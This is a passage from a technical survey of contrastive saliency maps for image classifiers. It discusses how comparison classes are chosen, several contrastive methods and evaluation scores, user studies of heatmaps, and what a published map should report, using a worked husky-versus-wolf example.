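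The similarity between look-alike classes changes during training. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, followed six networks as they learned the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. The similarity between each class and its nearest 5 percent of classes rose at first, peaking after about 15 passes through the data in convolutional networks and about 40 in vision transformers. It then fell as the networks learned to separate similar classes. A contrast between look-alikes may therefore be fainter in a network whose training stopped early.

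#### A trivial difference at full brightness

Suppose the wolf weights moved 99 percent of the way towards the husky weights. The husky-minus-wolf map would shrink to (0.08, 0, −0.04, 0) and the logit gap to 0.01. In a choice between these two classes, the network would give husky a probability of 50.25 percent, compared with 73 percent under the original weights. Yet after ReLU and rescaling, the map would be (1, 0, 0, 0) in both cases.

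Printing the map's raw peak value beside the picture would warn the viewer, since the peak is 8 in one case and 0.08 in the other. The logit gap is a less reliable warning, because strong evidence for each class can cancel out and leave a small gap.

The remainder in CASE, the projection method by Williamson and colleagues, can shrink in the same way. With a single comparison class, the share of the target's gradient left after the projection is the sine of the angle between the two classes' gradients, which is about 0.77 for husky and wolf.

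### Ways of choosing the rival

A user with no particular comparison class in mind needs a rule for choosing one. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists several from earlier work: all other classes together, any other class, the second most probable class, the user's own choice, or the class a smaller model predicts. Other rules use the classifier weights or the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network labels photographs of one class as another. A rule can also use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific and supplies the hierarchy for ImageNet's classes.

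These rules can each select a different comparison class for the same photograph. Suppose the invented classifier has two more classes. "Shih-tzu" has a weight of 1.5 on fur. "Sled" has a weight of 1 on snow and a large weight on a new channel for sled runners, which are absent from this picture. Suppose also that many husky photographs in the validation set show a sled, and that the network often labels them "sled".

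| Rule | Rival chosen | Reason | Husky minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest classifier weights | Malamute | Cosine similarity of 0.95 | (2, 4, 0, 0) |
| Confusion matrix | Sled | Often in the same photographs | (12, 8, −4, 0) |
| Second most probable class | Wolf | Logit of 4 for this photograph | (8, 0, −4, 0) |
| WordNet group | Malamute and shih-tzu, averaged | Both are dogs, and a wolf is not | (5.5, 3, 0, 0) |

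The brightest cell is on the body when the rival is malamute and on the face for the other rivals. All four maps are correct, but a viewer cannot interpret any of them without knowing which rival the software chose.

Comparing classifier weights requires no images and gives the same comparison class for every photograph of a given class. The choice may still depend on the network, however. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that related classes form similar groups in the weights of different classifiers, but that the order of the nearest neighbours varies. For example, the husky class might be close to malamutes and wolves in two networks, but closest to malamutes in one and to wolves in the other. Averaging over a few neighbours should therefore give more consistent results across networks than using only the nearest one.

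A confusion matrix records actual mistakes, but resemblance is only one cause of them. The late-training errors that Filus and Żarski inspected included images of a dog hidden in a box and an ant much smaller than the other objects. The counts can also be very small. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a network with 80 percent accuracy makes about ten errors per class, and the third most common confusion for a class may come from a single photograph.

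A network may also confuse two classes more often in one direction than the other, for example by labelling many huskies as wolves but few wolves as huskies. To check whether a prediction of "husky" is right, the useful comparison would be with the classes that the network mistakes for huskies, which may differ from the classes it mistakes huskies for. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, average the two directions to get one similarity for each pair of classes, which discards the difference between them.

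WordNet organizes classes by meaning, which matches appearance only loosely. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, gave one photograph of a screwdriver a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". The two classes are far apart in WordNet, so choosing comparison classes by WordNet group would not have paired them. Xie and colleagues found that the plain Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical, while the contrast maps highlighted the handle for the screwdriver and the shaft for the syringe.

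Even so, WordNet is far better than a random choice. When the networks in Filus and Żarski's study made a mistake late in training, the wrong answer was on average about a quarter of the way down the list of classes ranked by their WordNet closeness to the correct one. *Semantic Depth Matters* also offers a way to investigate a surprising pair of classes with similar weights, by finding the training photographs of each class that best match the other's weights. The user can then see whether the classes share a shape or only a setting.

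Changing the comparison class also moves the highlighted region in real networks. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Zhang and colleagues' plain map highlighted the yellow neck and chest, which similar species also have. Subtracting the three most similar species one at a time moved the highlight to the wing, the head and the back.

Their scores are less useful for deciding which rival is best. On Birds-525, the relative confidence drop fell from 0.198 with the second most probable class as the rival to 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth, the same as with no rival. But a map that correctly showed what separates the target from the fourth class would score badly, because this measure doesn't test for that difference.

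### Contrasting between groups and then within them

The second most probable class is specific to the photograph, but it may refer to a different object. Xie and colleagues show a picture with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. ResNet-50 gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. A contrast with the second most probable class would compare the cello with the guitar beside it, but the violin is the more interesting comparison because it is an alternative label for the same object. A map of the cello's probability has the same problem, since about half of its comparison is with the acoustic guitar and only 13 percent is with the violin.

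Xie and colleagues' solution, contrastive whole-output explanation, separates these comparisons. It first sorts all the classes into confusion clusters. They run the network on the training photographs and treat each photograph's list of top classes as a short document. They then apply a method for finding topics in text, which groups class names that often appear in the same lists. For the picture above, this puts cello and violin in one cluster and the guitars and banjo in another.

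The method then draws maps, first contrasting each cluster with the others, which in this example separates the right side of the picture from the left. Then it contrasts each class with the others in that cluster, keeping only the regions where the cluster's map is positive. In the example, the bottom of the instrument's body supported "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings supported "violin".

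To map a whole cluster $C$, they give it the logit

$$z_C = \ln \sum_{c \in C} e^{S_c}$$

The gradient of this logit is the average of the gradients for the cluster's members, weighted by their probabilities. In the original three-class classifier, a cluster of husky and wolf has the map (9.8, 8, 1.1, 0). Subtracting the car map gives (11.8, 12, 1.1, 0), which shows the whole animal. In the second stage, husky minus wolf leaves the face after ReLU, and wolf minus husky leaves the snow. The first stage therefore reproduces the contrast with an unlike class and the second reproduces the contrast with a look-alike, so the user can tell which contrast each map shows.

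However, restricting the second stage to the cluster's own region can remove real evidence. Suppose the other cluster contained "sled" instead of "car". The first map would be (9.8, 8, −2.9, 0), because snow supports sled more than it supports the animals. The snow would then be outside the cluster's region. Snow is the only evidence for wolf over husky, so the wolf map would be blank.

The clusters also contain classes that appear together but don't look alike, such as "mouse" and "computer keyboard". Xie and colleagues defend this by treating the pair as one composite object with two competing labels. The second stage then separates the two objects' locations, as an ordinary contrast between different objects would.

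They tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs by deleting the brightest pixels of each map. They tracked the target's probability multiplied by one minus the combined probability of its rivals in the same cluster. With a good contrast map, this product should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the area was 0.00754 for plain maps, 0.00719 when they subtracted all the other top classes at once, and 0.00578 with two stages. But the test uses the same rivals as the second stage, so it favours the two-stage method, just as the relative confidence drop favours Finer-CAM.

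In a user study, 120 participants each saw heatmaps for a pair of confusable classes and had to match them to the two labels. Graduate students in machine learning were right 45 percent of the time with plain maps and 83 percent with the two-stage method. First-year undergraduates scored 40 and 75 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the plain maps did not help with this task.

The study provides less evidence about the value of clusters. It left out single-stage subtraction, partly because this is identical to the two-stage method when all the top classes belong to one cluster. The single-stage method it included, which scored 57 and 51 percent, instead multiplies the target's map by an inverted map of its rivals. The improvement could therefore come mostly from subtracting the rival rather than from the clusters. Maps are also easier to match to labels when they agree with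 what people already know. In one example, the map for "ambulance" highlighted a red cross, which anyone could match to the label whether or not the network had relied on it.

### Real photographs as the comparison

All the rivals so far are lists of weights in the network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare the photograph with a set of real examples instead. They average each channel over the photograph to get a list of values $\mathbf{z}$ and do the same for every reference photograph. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the reference lists, they look for the channel weights that maximise

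$$J(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\big(\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\big)^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{S}_v \mathbf{w}}$$

where the matrix $\mathbf{S}_v$ measures how much the references vary among themselves. The solution is

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \mathbf{S}_v^{-1}(\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

and the map is the sum of the feature maps with these weights. A channel gets a large weight if the photograph differs from the references in a feature that varies little among them.

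The husky photograph has channel means of 1.5 for fur, 1 for the face mask and 1 for snow. Suppose all the channels vary equally and independently. If the references are wolves with the same average fur and snow but no mask, only the mask gets a weight, and the map is proportional to (4, 0, 0, 0). If the references are cars on dry roads, with zero in all three channels, the map is proportional to (7, 6, 4, 0).

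In both maps, the brightness of the snow doesn't match the classifier's weights. When the husky is compared with wolves, the snow disappears because the wolf photographs contain just as much of it, even though snow raises the wolf logit and not the husky logit. When the husky is compared with cars, the snow is bright, even though it doesn't affect the husky logit or the car logit. The method therefore shows how a photograph differs from the references in the features the network has learned. These differences are not necessarily what the classifier uses to choose between the classes.

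Because of this independence, no common shift of the class weights can affect the map, and the method works on networks that have no classifier. The references can even come from the target's own class. For handwritten zeros that a network misread, mostly as sixes, *DiffCAM* used ordinary zeros as the references, and the maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves. These oddities are plausible causes of the errors, but the maps alone don't establish that they caused them.

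Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend similar classes as references for ImageNet, and use the 100 class averages nearest to the photograph. With ResNet-50, *DiffCAM* located objects about as well as LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.534 against 0.535. On chest X-rays with marked areas of pneumonia, *DiffCAM* had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM (higher is better).

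They also compared random and similar rivals on the CUB-200 birds, whose annotations list the attributes of each part for each species. The precision of the highlighted regions was 0.83 when the rival was a random species and 0.61 when it was a similar one. Precision also fell for three other methods, with the smallest drop from 0.74 to 0.56. Look-alikes may be harder to explain, but chance probably accounts for some of the difference. Two random species differ in more parts, so a region placed at random is more likely to fall on a part that differs.

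### Questions about a class and questions about a group

The comparison can also change how broad the target is. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify users' questions in two ways. A question may be about the target alone ("Why husky?") or compare it with something else ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It may also concern a single class or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). The two can be combined, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?" and "Why car and not truck?". They argue that a map can mislead users who have a different question in mind. An unstated comparison class can cause the same problem.

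A map for "Why dog?" highlights the features common to dogs only if the competing classes outside the group are unlike all the dogs. In the invented classifier with all six classes, a map of the log-odds for the dogs together is about (7.4, −0.4, −4.0, 0). The face is bright and the shared fur is almost absent, because the main alternative to "dog" in this photograph is a wolf.

#### The four scores

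Elisha and colleagues propose four scores based on masking. They black out the brightest 10 percent of pixels in a map, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. Each score is the area under the curve of the corresponding quantity below. All the quantities use softmax probabilities.

| Score | Question | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why class B and not class A? | Probability of A minus probability of B, after masking |
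| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why class A and not others in its group? | Half the sum of the fall in A and the average rise in the others |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why this group? | Average fall across the group's classes |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why this group and not another? | Half the sum of the average fall in one group and the average rise in the other |

They formed the groups from WordNet, merging small ones until each had at least five classes. The group "car", for example, has ten, from sports car to ambulance. They tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two sizes of vision transformer on photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. They count ten explanation methods, five for each kind of network, with Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) on both lists. For each question, they adapted the methods to explain a suitable combination of class scores. These are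 the ImageNet results for ResNet-50 and the larger transformer, ViT-B, where higher is better:

| Network | Method | PGS | CGS | CGC | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | IIA | 46.17 | 36.4 | 5.38 | 25.07 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 42.58 | 32.5 | 4.52 | 22.64 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 41.66 | 31.6 | 4.40 | 22.10 |
| ResNet-50 | SHAP | 33.16 | 26.9 | 3.32 | 15.91 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 27.64 | 23.5 | 2.68 | 13.48 |
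| ViT-B | IIA | 39.24 | 29.7 | 4.51 | 20.12 |
| ViT-B | Transformer Attribution | 37.21 | 27.1 | 4.07 | 18.47 |
| ViT-B | Generic Attention Explainability | 36.59 | 26.7 | 3.99 | 18.24 |
| ViT-B | Attention Rollout | 30.20 | 22.5 | 3.15 | 14.66 |
| ViT-B | Grad-CAM for transformers | 26.81 | 20.6 | 2.70 | 12.49 |

IIA, which combines gradients from several layers, came first on every score except CDROP, an earlier contrastive score by Xie and colleagues, where it came third behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and two of the co-authors had helped develop IIA. Elisha and colleagues take the CDROP result as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but it could equally reflect a weakness of IIA.

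The methods rank in the same order on all four scores, and ConvNeXt and the smaller transformer give the same rankings on ImageNet. The scores therefore give little evidence that different questions require different methods, but they may still show whether a map answers the question it was drawn for.

#### Can the columns be compared?

For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the score was 42.58 for a group and 4.52 for a class against its group. Elisha and colleagues conclude that groups are easier to explain, probably because the classes within a group share so many features. The two scores come from different formulas, which, as printed, do not support the comparison. The conclusion is still plausible, since there is less difference between look-alike classes for a map to show.

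Suppose a group contains five dog classes, with husky at a probability of 0.80 and the others at 0.04 each. A mask that hides the whole animal might reduce all five to zero. The group score (PGS) at that step is the average fall, 0.96/5 = 0.19. The class-within-group score (CGC) is half of 0.80 − 0.04, or 0.38. The mask therefore gets twice as much credit for separating huskies from other dogs as for explaining "dog", even though it does not separate them at all.

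The scores also have different maximums. Probabilities add up to 1 and each group has at least five classes, so the average fall across a group can't exceed 0.2. The class-within-group score can reach about 0.6. Elisha and colleagues do not state the scale of their results, but if the numbers are percentages, the 42.58 in the table is more than twice the maximum for a group. The table must therefore use another scale or a different formula.

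The ratio between the two columns is also suspiciously steady, with the group score between 8.4 and 10.6 times the class-within-group score across all 60 combinations of dataset, network and method. This looks more like a difference in units than a difference in how hard the questions are. If the gap measured difficulty, methods that are better at fine distinctions should narrow it noticeably.

The maps themselves may also lower the class-within-group score. To adapt methods that had no version for groups, Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the scores of the other classes in the group. This is reasonable for probabilities, because the probability of "another dog" is a sum. But it subtracts too much for logits, which they use in their worked example of contrastive Grad-CAM. Subtracting the sum of malamute and shih-tzu from husky gives (−1, −2, 0, 0), so the husky's own face seems to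 count against it. Subtracting their average gives (5.5, 3, 0, 0). The error would be much larger in a group with nine other cars.

Comparing methods within one column avoids most of these problems, because every method is scored with the same formula. Comparing scores between questions would need a common reference, such as the score of a random mask and the best score any mask could reach for each question. A map's position between those two scores would then mean the same thing for "Why dog?" as for "Why husky and not other dogs?".

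## What a map can and cannot say about a decision

Someone who looks at a heatmap for "husky" usually wants to know why the network chose husky. The case against using a plain map for this has four steps:

1. A plain map shows how much each region adds to the target's logit or takes away from it.
2. A softmax classifier chooses the class with the highest logit, so its choice depends only on the differences between logits.
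3. A region that adds the same amount to two logits makes no difference to which of them is higher.
4. A plain map gives no information about what a region adds to any other logit.

It follows that a plain map alone does not show why the target beat a particular rival.

### How far the argument holds

The first step is exact only for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. For other networks, the viewer can infer even less about the decision from the map.

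The second step depends on the softmax. In a network with a separate sigmoid for each class, the decision depends only on whether the husky logit passes a fixed threshold, so a plain map does show why the answer was yes.

The conclusion applies only to a single map considered alone. Anyone who has the raw husky and wolf maps can compare the two classes by subtracting one map from the other. Published maps rarely allow this because the software has usually rescaled each one separately.

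Whether evidence counts as shared depends on which classes are compared, so evidence that husky shares with wolf can still explain why husky beat car. If we cover the husky's body, the husky and wolf logits both fall by 2 and the car logit rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Husky's lead over wolf stays at 1, but its lead over car falls from 6.5 to 3.5. The body therefore accounts for none of husky's lead over wolf and nearly half of its lead over car.

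Centred weights weaken the argument further, because they make a plain map a comparison with the average class. The map still doesn't show why the model chose one class over its closest competitors. This is often what a user wants to know, since the reason for rejecting a very different class, such as "bus" for a photo of a husky, is already obvious.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers reached a similar view of explanation. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that a cause may explain an event relative to one alternative but not another. Suppose India has a famine. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years. If other countries had the same drought, it does not explain why the famine struck India and not them, though a failure to store food might.

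Another of Lipton's examples is closer to the case of the husky's fur. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His good friends at Monash were one cause, but he had good friends at Oxford too, so friendship does not explain the choice. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford sent none. Under Lipton's 1990 rule, which the computer scientist Tim Miller quotes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), an explanation must cite a cause of the actual outcome and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the alternative. Fur raises the husky and wolf logits equally, so by this rule it cannot explain why the classifier chose husky rather than wolf, but the face mask can.

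Lipton admits that the rule is hard to apply when there is no second real case, and it is not obvious what would count as the "corresponding event". A linear classifier avoids this difficulty because the counterpart of fur's effect on the husky logit is fur's effect on the wolf logit, and both are numbers.

He also leaves open what an explanation should include when some differences favor a class and others count against it. For husky against wolf, the face mask adds 2 to husky's lead and the snow subtracts 1. People asked "why husky?" would usually mention the mask and leave out the snow, because the snow counts against husky. A contrast map also leaves out the snow after ReLU, which removes negative values. Someone checking how close the decision was needs those values too.

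Miller gives two reasons why people ask contrastive questions. The alternative they name shows what they had expected, and so what they don't understand. An answer limited to the difference is also simpler to give and to follow than a full causal history. Both reasons suggest that the user should choose the comparison class where possible, because the second most probable class, if software picks it automatically, may not be the one the user expected.

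Some philosophers hold that every scientific explanation is contrastive, others hold that none genuinely is, and a third position is that the two sides disagree only about language (Shan, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*). The argument about plain maps holds whichever view is right, because its second step is about the softmax, not the nature of explanation. But the dispute is a good reason not to assume that every user has a rival class in mind.

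### When a plain map is what the user needs

Some users want to know only what the network responded to. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on validation images from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78 percent of the doctor pictures from the search, and women in 93 percent of the nurse pictures. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained network reached 90 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set.

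None of this required naming a comparison class. The suspicion came from the maps, was supported by the counts, and was then tested by retraining. A contrast map would probably have shown the same thing, since hairstyle separated the two classes.

However, a contrast map can hide a wrong feature that both classes rely on. Suppose the invented classifier had learned a snow weight of 3 for both husky and wolf, and 0 for car. The plain husky map would be (12, 8, 12, 0), with the snow as bright as the face. The husky minus wolf map would be (8, 0, 0, 0), which would suggest that the network uses the animal's face and not the background. But for an image of a car parked in the same snow, with no animal present, the logits would be 3 for husky, 3 for wolf and 0 for car, giving husky and wolf a probability of 49 percent each.

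The contrast map correctly shows that snow doesn't affect the choice between husky and wolf, but a map of one choice isn't a check on the whole network. The husky-minus-car map, (14, 12, 12, 0), and the plain map both show the snow clearly. To look for reliance on backgrounds, it is therefore better to start with a plain map or a contrast with a dissimilar class, and to use a similar class only to find out what settled a close decision.

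### The husky and the flute

The best-known example of maps that fail to separate two classes also involves a husky. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two attention maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Rudin concludes that we can know which parts of an image a network uses without knowing how it uses them, though such a map can still help show which parts the network leaves out.

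Rudin also objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label. If the maps for every class were identical, a reader who saw only the correct one would trust both the method and the network, even if the network were always wrong.

But two maps can look identical even when their values are very different. Suppose we add a "flute" class to the invented classifier, with a weight of 0.1 on fur and 0.1 on the face mask. Its map is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and its logit is 0.25, all one-twentieth of the husky's values. Rescaling turns both maps into (1, 0.67, 0, 0). On a shared colour scale, the flute map would be almost black, and the reader would see that the dog is hardly any evidence for a flute. We cannot tell from the two pictures whether scaling accounts for Rudin's own figure.

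Subtracting the flute would not change the map either. Husky minus flute is (11.4, 7.6, 0, 0), which rescales to the same values. Here the contrast map should look like the plain one, because everything that supports husky also supports it over flute.

Part of Rudin's criticism applies whichever classes are compared, because a map shows where in the image the evidence is but not what it is. The husky-minus-wolf map is bright on the face, but it doesn't show whether the network is using the colour of the mask, the shape of the ears or the eyes. We know which it is in the invented classifier because the channels have names, unlike those in a real network.

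An example from Selvaraju and colleagues illustrates a related point more strongly, although they present it as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial changes to an image. They altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals.

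The boxer map is less reassuring as evidence about the decision. Those probabilities mean that the airliner logit was about 46 higher than the boxer logit, and the boxer map does not show this. The map may be accurate about what raises the boxer logit, but a viewer who saw only that map would have good reason to think the network had recognised the dog.

### What readers take from the maps

Experiments are needed to show whether people draw the right conclusions from heatmaps, and most have tested an easier task than working out why a classifier chose one class over another.

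An early test measured only whether readers could tell which class a map was for. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that each contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, drew maps for each kind, and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map depicted. The test covered 90 pairs of image and category and four visualisation methods, with nine ratings for each picture. Workers were right 44.44 percent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the fine-grained guided backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

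Guessing between two categories should give about 50 percent, so even the better figure is modest. The two objects also stood in different places, so a reader can pass this test if the map falls on the right object. Passing is therefore little evidence about maps for two candidate labels for the same animal.

In a second experiment in the same paper, 54 workers compared two networks that had both given the correct answer, judging only from their maps. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the more accurate network 1.00 points more reliable when the maps came from guided backpropagation and 1.27 points when they came from Guided Grad-CAM. Maps can evidently carry some information about a network's quality, even when the predictions are identical.

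#### Removing what the classes share

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing shared evidence helps readers. They used networks that match images to text, such as CLIP, in which a list of numbers computed from the word "sheep" serves as the class weights. The standard maps for "sheep" highlighted the horse and the dog in a photograph that contained no sheep.

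Their explanation resembles the one for look-alike classes. If the lists for two words $A$ and $B$ both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, then for methods that are linear in the text

$$M_B = \cos\theta \, M_A + M_{\text{rest}}$$

where $M_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of $B$ at right angles to $A$. The map for an absent sheep therefore contains a faded copy of the map for the dog. The formula does not guarantee that the copy will be visible, because the other term can cancel it. But the overlap is large, with an average cosine of 0.59 between the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A cosine that high implies that the average of all the lists is about 0.77 times as long as a single one. Much of the overlap may therefore be a part common to every class, which one could remove by centring.

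Bilgiç and colleagues instead list concepts related to the target and remove the directions it shares with them from its text representation, much as CASE does with gradients. They showed 200 people heatmaps from a set of 1,500, some made with this step and some without, and asked which class the model was focusing on. Participants were more accurate and more confident when the step was used, and they trusted the explanation more after learning the correct class.

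This is the right kind of question because it has a correct answer. But every photograph contained at least two different objects, so the study has the same weakness as the 2016 test. Xie and colleagues' experiment with confusable pairs is closer to the husky and wolf problem. Subtraction greatly improved how well people matched maps to labels, but that task only required matching a picture to a name. A harder test would ask people to predict which region, if covered, would change the classifier's answer from husky to wolf.

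#### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people notice that a network is mistaken. Each of its 19 studies recruited 50 online participants. In the main task, participants saw one photograph with four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different class the network had considered, and chose the map for the correct class. The class names were hidden so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They also chose the class they thought the network had predicted. In a separate task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and said whether they believed it. The figures are percentages, and guessing would give 25 in the first two result columns.

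| Photographs | Network's prediction | Chose the correct class | Chose the network's class | Believed a single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | Right | 71.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | Wrong | 26.4 | 53.6 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet | Right | 51.2 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 30.0 | 35.6 | 55.2 |

When the network was wrong about a bird, participants identified its prediction about twice as often as the correct species. The maps seem to have helped them somewhat to work out which class the network favoured, but hardly at all to judge whether it was right. Even a faithful map could hardly help with that, since it shows the evidence as the network weighed it. The last column is worrying because people shown a single map believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions about birds, nearly the same share as for correct predictions.

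Four maps side by side let participants compare classes, and this helped when the network was right. It helped more with birds than with ImageNet's varied classes, which is surprising if look-alike species produce look-alike maps. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that maps for correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. If so, participants may have chosen the tidiest map instead of comparing evidence. Telling them the photograph's true class did not help, and their accuracy on correctly classified ImageNet photographs fell from 51.2 to 49.2 percent.

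#### Confidence is not understanding

Other studies measure how convincing readers find a map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, designed a method for questions such as "Why flamingo, rather than spoonbill?". It makes small changes to the photograph that lower one class's logit and raise the other's while holding the remaining logits steady, then maps where the network's weighted features have changed. The researchers asked 100 engineering students to rate these contrastive maps and two other kinds from 1 to 5 for ten sets of ImageNet questions. The contrastive maps averaged 4.343, Grad-CAM 4.022 and I-GOS 2.927. Afterwards, 92 percent of the students said the contrastive explanations had increased their confidence in the model.

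None of these ratings had a right answer, so a student who misread a map but found it persuasive would have scored it as highly as one who understood it. *HIVE* found that people already trust wrong predictions too readily, so higher confidence is not obviously a benefit. Its participants also rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered the rating to 3.5 after seeing their scores.

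Newer work still collects ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rate gradient maps on whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. The ratings measure whether people feel they understand the decision, and no question tested whether they did.

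Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies that measured what people could do with such maps, excluding those that only asked for opinions. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 55.3 percent found a benefit in at least one comparison, 29.8 percent found harm in at least one, and 70.2 percent found no effect in at least one. A single study could report all three, so these figures show how mixed the results are but not how large the effects were. Maps helped people judge the network mostly when it was wrong, and helped them classify images mostly when it was right.

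The method used to draw the map made surprisingly little difference in Müller's review, which is a reason to doubt that contrast maps will greatly improve how well people understand a classifier. But a comparison class matters most when people easily confuse the classes, and only 17.6 percent of the studies used such classes.

### The comparison inside a masking test

Because studies with people are slow, researchers usually rely on masking tests, which look like direct tests of one class. If the score is a probability, however, the test is a comparison with every rival, as the invented classifier shows:

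| Change to the photograph | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Car logit | Husky probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.730 |
| Cover the face | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.265 |
| Cover the body | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.715 |
| Cover the snow | 5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.880 |
| Cover the sky with white | 5 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.500 |

Covering the body lowers the husky logit by 40 percent, but the husky probability barely changes because the wolf logit falls by just as much. The plain map, which highlights the body, would therefore score poorly on a test that measures the change in probability but well on one that measures the change in the logit.

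The last row assumes that the network mistakes the white patch for snow. The snow channel then has a value of 4 in the sky cell, the wolf logit rises to 5, and the husky probability drops by 0.23. The patch removes no evidence for husky, so the whole drop comes from the higher wolf logit. The drop would still count in favor of a map that had wrongly highlighted the sky.

Such side effects are common enough that Wang and colleagues propose a score that penalises them. It divides the fall in the target's logit by a quantity that grows as the other classes' outputs change:

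$$\frac{S_t(x) - S_t(x')}{1 + D}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $D$ is the average divergence between the other classes' outputs before and after the change. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the paper's method scored 5.959, compared with 4.426 for an established masking method and 1.138 for random noise. A high score was expected because the method is designed to hold the other logits steady.

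Whether masking should leave the rival classes' logits unchanged depends on what the test is for. Changes in the wolf logit are a distraction if the map explains only the husky logit, but they matter as much as changes in the husky logit if it explains why husky beat wolf. In that case, a score that penalizes them would give a good map a lower rating. Elisha and colleagues object that this score never considers a specific alternative class. They also note that the standard deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the brightest pixels step by step, don't measure whether a map separates one class from a similar one. Reporting the target's and the rival's logits separately, before and after masking, would let a reader judge both kinds of explanation from the same experiment.

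A second problem with the white patch is that it makes the photograph unlike any the network learned from, so the change in the network's output combines the loss of the hidden content with the effect of the patch itself. Wang and colleagues fill removed areas with a heavily blurred copy of the image, partly because this keeps it closer to the training photographs. Elisha and colleagues, who black out most of the photograph by the end of their tests, repeated them with blur, noise and other fillings and found the same trends. This is good evidence that their ranking of methods does not depend on the filling, but it does not show that any single fall in probability measures only the importance of the region removed. Covering random regions of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from damage to the image in general.

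### What a published map should state

The same photograph, network and class can produce very different heatmaps, and a reader cannot tell from a heatmap which choices produced it. Reporting six details would remove most of the ambiguity.

| Detail | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The class or group, and whether the network predicted it | The husky map peaks on the face and the wolf map on the body |
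| Score explained | Logit, probability, log-odds or a difference of logits | The body is two-thirds as bright as the face for the husky logit and almost dark for the husky probability |
| Comparison class | Which classes, who or what chose them, and how much of their score the method subtracted | The body has a value of 12 against car and 0 against wolf |
| Layer | The exact layer that supplied the feature maps | Earlier layers often respond to several classes at once |
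| Negative values | Whether the map keeps them, and at what step the software removed any | ReLU hides the snow that counts against husky |
| Scaling | The range of the colours, the raw peak, and whether several maps share one scale | Peaks of 8 and 0.08 look the same after rescaling |

Wang and Wang ask researchers to state the score whenever they apply an explanation method. The layer also needs an exact name, because "a late layer" can refer to any of several layers whose maps differ greatly. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from neighbouring layers of a ResNet were mostly similar but changed more sharply where the network reduces the size of its feature maps. Rudin's criticism is also a reason to print the map for at least one wrong class beside the map for the right one, on the same scale.

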